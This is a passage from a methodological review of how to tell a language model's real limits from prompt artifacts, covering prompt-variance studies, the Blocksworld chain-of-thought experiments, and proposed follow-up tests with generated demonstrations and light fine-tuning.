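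Such shares depend on how researchers count the interaction between prompt and model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares models in different harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions) and adds the interaction between model and harness to the harness's share. Li, Fan and Zhuang report the interaction separately. Suppose models account for 40% of the variation, prompts for 20%, interactions for 30% and random runs for 10%. The prompt's share is 50% with the interaction included and 20% without it, so readers need to see all four parts.

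In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how often small changes to a prompt altered a model's answers. They paraphrased questions and added typing errors, extra spaces and quotation marks. They then split the variance in each model's results into a part due to consistent differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to differences between versions of the same question.

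The second part was about half the total for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits because each version ran only once, so they include random variation. Average accuracy may also change little even when the share is large. If a model's accuracy is 75%, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. If half of that comes from the prompt, two versions will give different results on about 19% of questions, but the gains and losses may largely cancel out in the average.

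The kind of change also mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst misspelling or similar change to the words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. If a model fails because of a typing error that any reader would ignore, most people would call that a weakness of the model rather than a fault in the prompt.

Better grading removes much, but not all, of the disagreement between prompts. On a school science test, Hua and colleagues measured how similar the rankings of four open models were across 12 prompt templates, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when a model judged the written answers. On GPQA Diamond, which is much harder, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the science test, 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more than 100, which suggests that a dozen may often be enough.

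*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) supports blaming the models because it found that prompts, including their interactions with models, account for little of the variation. This is a broader finding than the failure of particular prompts. However, the paper used only three types of prompt, one of them with chain of thought, which is a small sample of what users might try.

None of these studies provides what *FewMMBench* needs, because they did not sample different sets of demonstrations. Mizrahi and colleagues did not study the effect of demonstrations, and Li, Fan and Zhuang used one fixed selection for each number of demonstrations. The closest match is the earlier study of order that tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, but it did not compare the same demonstrations with and without rationales.

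### Making a claimed limit harder to escape

Even when a model fails with many prompts, the demonstrations may have been faulty or the prompts too vague. Researchers can rule out faulty demonstrations by producing them with a program or a proven method, so that they are correct by construction. To test whether vagueness is the problem, they can use prompts that range from very general to very specific. If they also increase the size of the problems, the results can show whether a model applies the method it was shown or only imitates examples of a similar size.

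#### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) combined all three in Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver moves labelled blocks one at a time into a goal arrangement. In the main test, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The demonstrations had stacks of two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems had three to twenty. A program checked every plan.

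The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved. The last three rows are chain-of-thought prompts, ordered from most general to most specific.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Demonstrations of stacking, no rationales | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Explanation of why each move is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
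| Method for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Method for building one stack | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3% with the most specific prompt, so its first score badly understated what it could do. But with every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks got taller. The method in the prompt works for any number of blocks, so a model that had learned it should have handled twenty almost as well as three. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples rather than learning a general procedure.

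Their figures do not support their further claim that only the most specific prompt came near this improvement. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with the method for any Blocksworld problem, and Claude 3 Opus did better with that method than with the more specific one. The drop with taller stacks is stronger evidence for a limit.

#### Coins, letters and sums

Stechly and colleagues found similar results when they gave GPT-4-Turbo longer versions of familiar tests. Demonstrations raised its accuracy in joining the last letters of several words from 10% to 51%, but the gain faded as the lists of words got longer. The model still tended to give the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The exception was coin-flip puzzles, where demonstrations helped the model solve every problem with up to four flips, and accuracy stayed above 90% until there were about 30.

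They also tested long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 single steps are possible, and every model they tried got all of them right, so they rule out accumulating errors as the reason for failure on long expressions. However, the models did those steps in isolation, while in a long expression a model also has to find the next step and copy the rest correctly. A model that did this correctly 98% of the time at each step would finish a 29-step expression without an error only 56% of the time.

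The wording of the prompt made a large difference here too. GPT-4-Turbo solved 50.4% of the expressions with demonstrations alone, and 69.3% of the same expressions when the prompt also explained that every intermediate result would be a single digit.

These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024, which later models quickly overtook. The same research group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved about 98% of a standard set of small Blocksworld problems without any demonstrations. It solved only about 24% of much longer ones. Failures now occurred mainly on larger problems, so anyone who claims a limit should state the model, the prompts and the size of the problems.

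#### The same test with images

Researchers could do something similar for image-and-text models. A program could draw pictures with a known number of objects, from two to perhaps thirty, and write each rationale from the data used to draw the picture. Nobody would need to rate these demonstrations, because the program would produce only correct answers and steps.

If accuracy fell with every prompt as the number of objects grew, that would suggest a limit of the model. If one of the more specific prompts kept accuracy high for any number of objects, the other prompts would be at fault. The experiment also needs a version without demonstrations, because a model that cannot clearly distinguish thirty small objects will fail with any prompt.

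#### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a model a little more training, which can reveal abilities that prompts do not. A researcher might use a few hundred worked examples, enough to teach the model what kind of answer to give but probably too few to teach a difficult skill from scratch. Fine-tuning can fix problems that are hard to fix with prompts, such as leaving out the final answer.

If accuracy rises quickly after a few examples, that suggests the model already had most of the ability and the earlier prompts failed to bring it out. If accuracy barely moves, the case for a limit in the model is much stronger. Stechly and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on written-out reasoning still failed to generalise in multiplication and puzzles.

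Neither result is conclusive. Training can create an ability as well as reveal one, so researchers should test the model on problems larger than those it trained on, or on different kinds of images. They should also report how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, since a jump after 20 is better evidence of an existing ability than a slow climb over 2,000. A failure may just mean that the training settings were poor, so they need to try several settings.

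### Matching evidence to claims

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports, assuming that the grading is sound and the experiment is large enough.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Annotators give high scores to a sample of single demonstrations | Most demonstrations in the collection look sound to people |
| Accuracy falls just as much in prompts where annotators find no faults | Faults that people can see probably do not explain the drop |
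| Correcting the rationales restores accuracy | Faulty rationales caused the drop |
| Correcting the rationales changes nothing, and neutral text does no harm | Rationales lower this model's accuracy with this type of prompt, even when they are correct |
| Neutral text lowers accuracy as much as rationales do | The length of the prompt or reply is the likely cause |
| Accuracy falls with nearly all of many varied prompt pairs | The model does worse with rationales across that range of prompts |
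| One reasonable prompt gives high accuracy on new questions | The model can do the task, so earlier failures do not show a limit on it |
| Accuracy falls as problems grow, with correct demonstrations and both general and specific prompts | The model does not reliably apply the method beyond a certain size with those prompts |
| Light fine-tuning with several settings also fails | The model probably has a real limit on this task, which more training might still remove |
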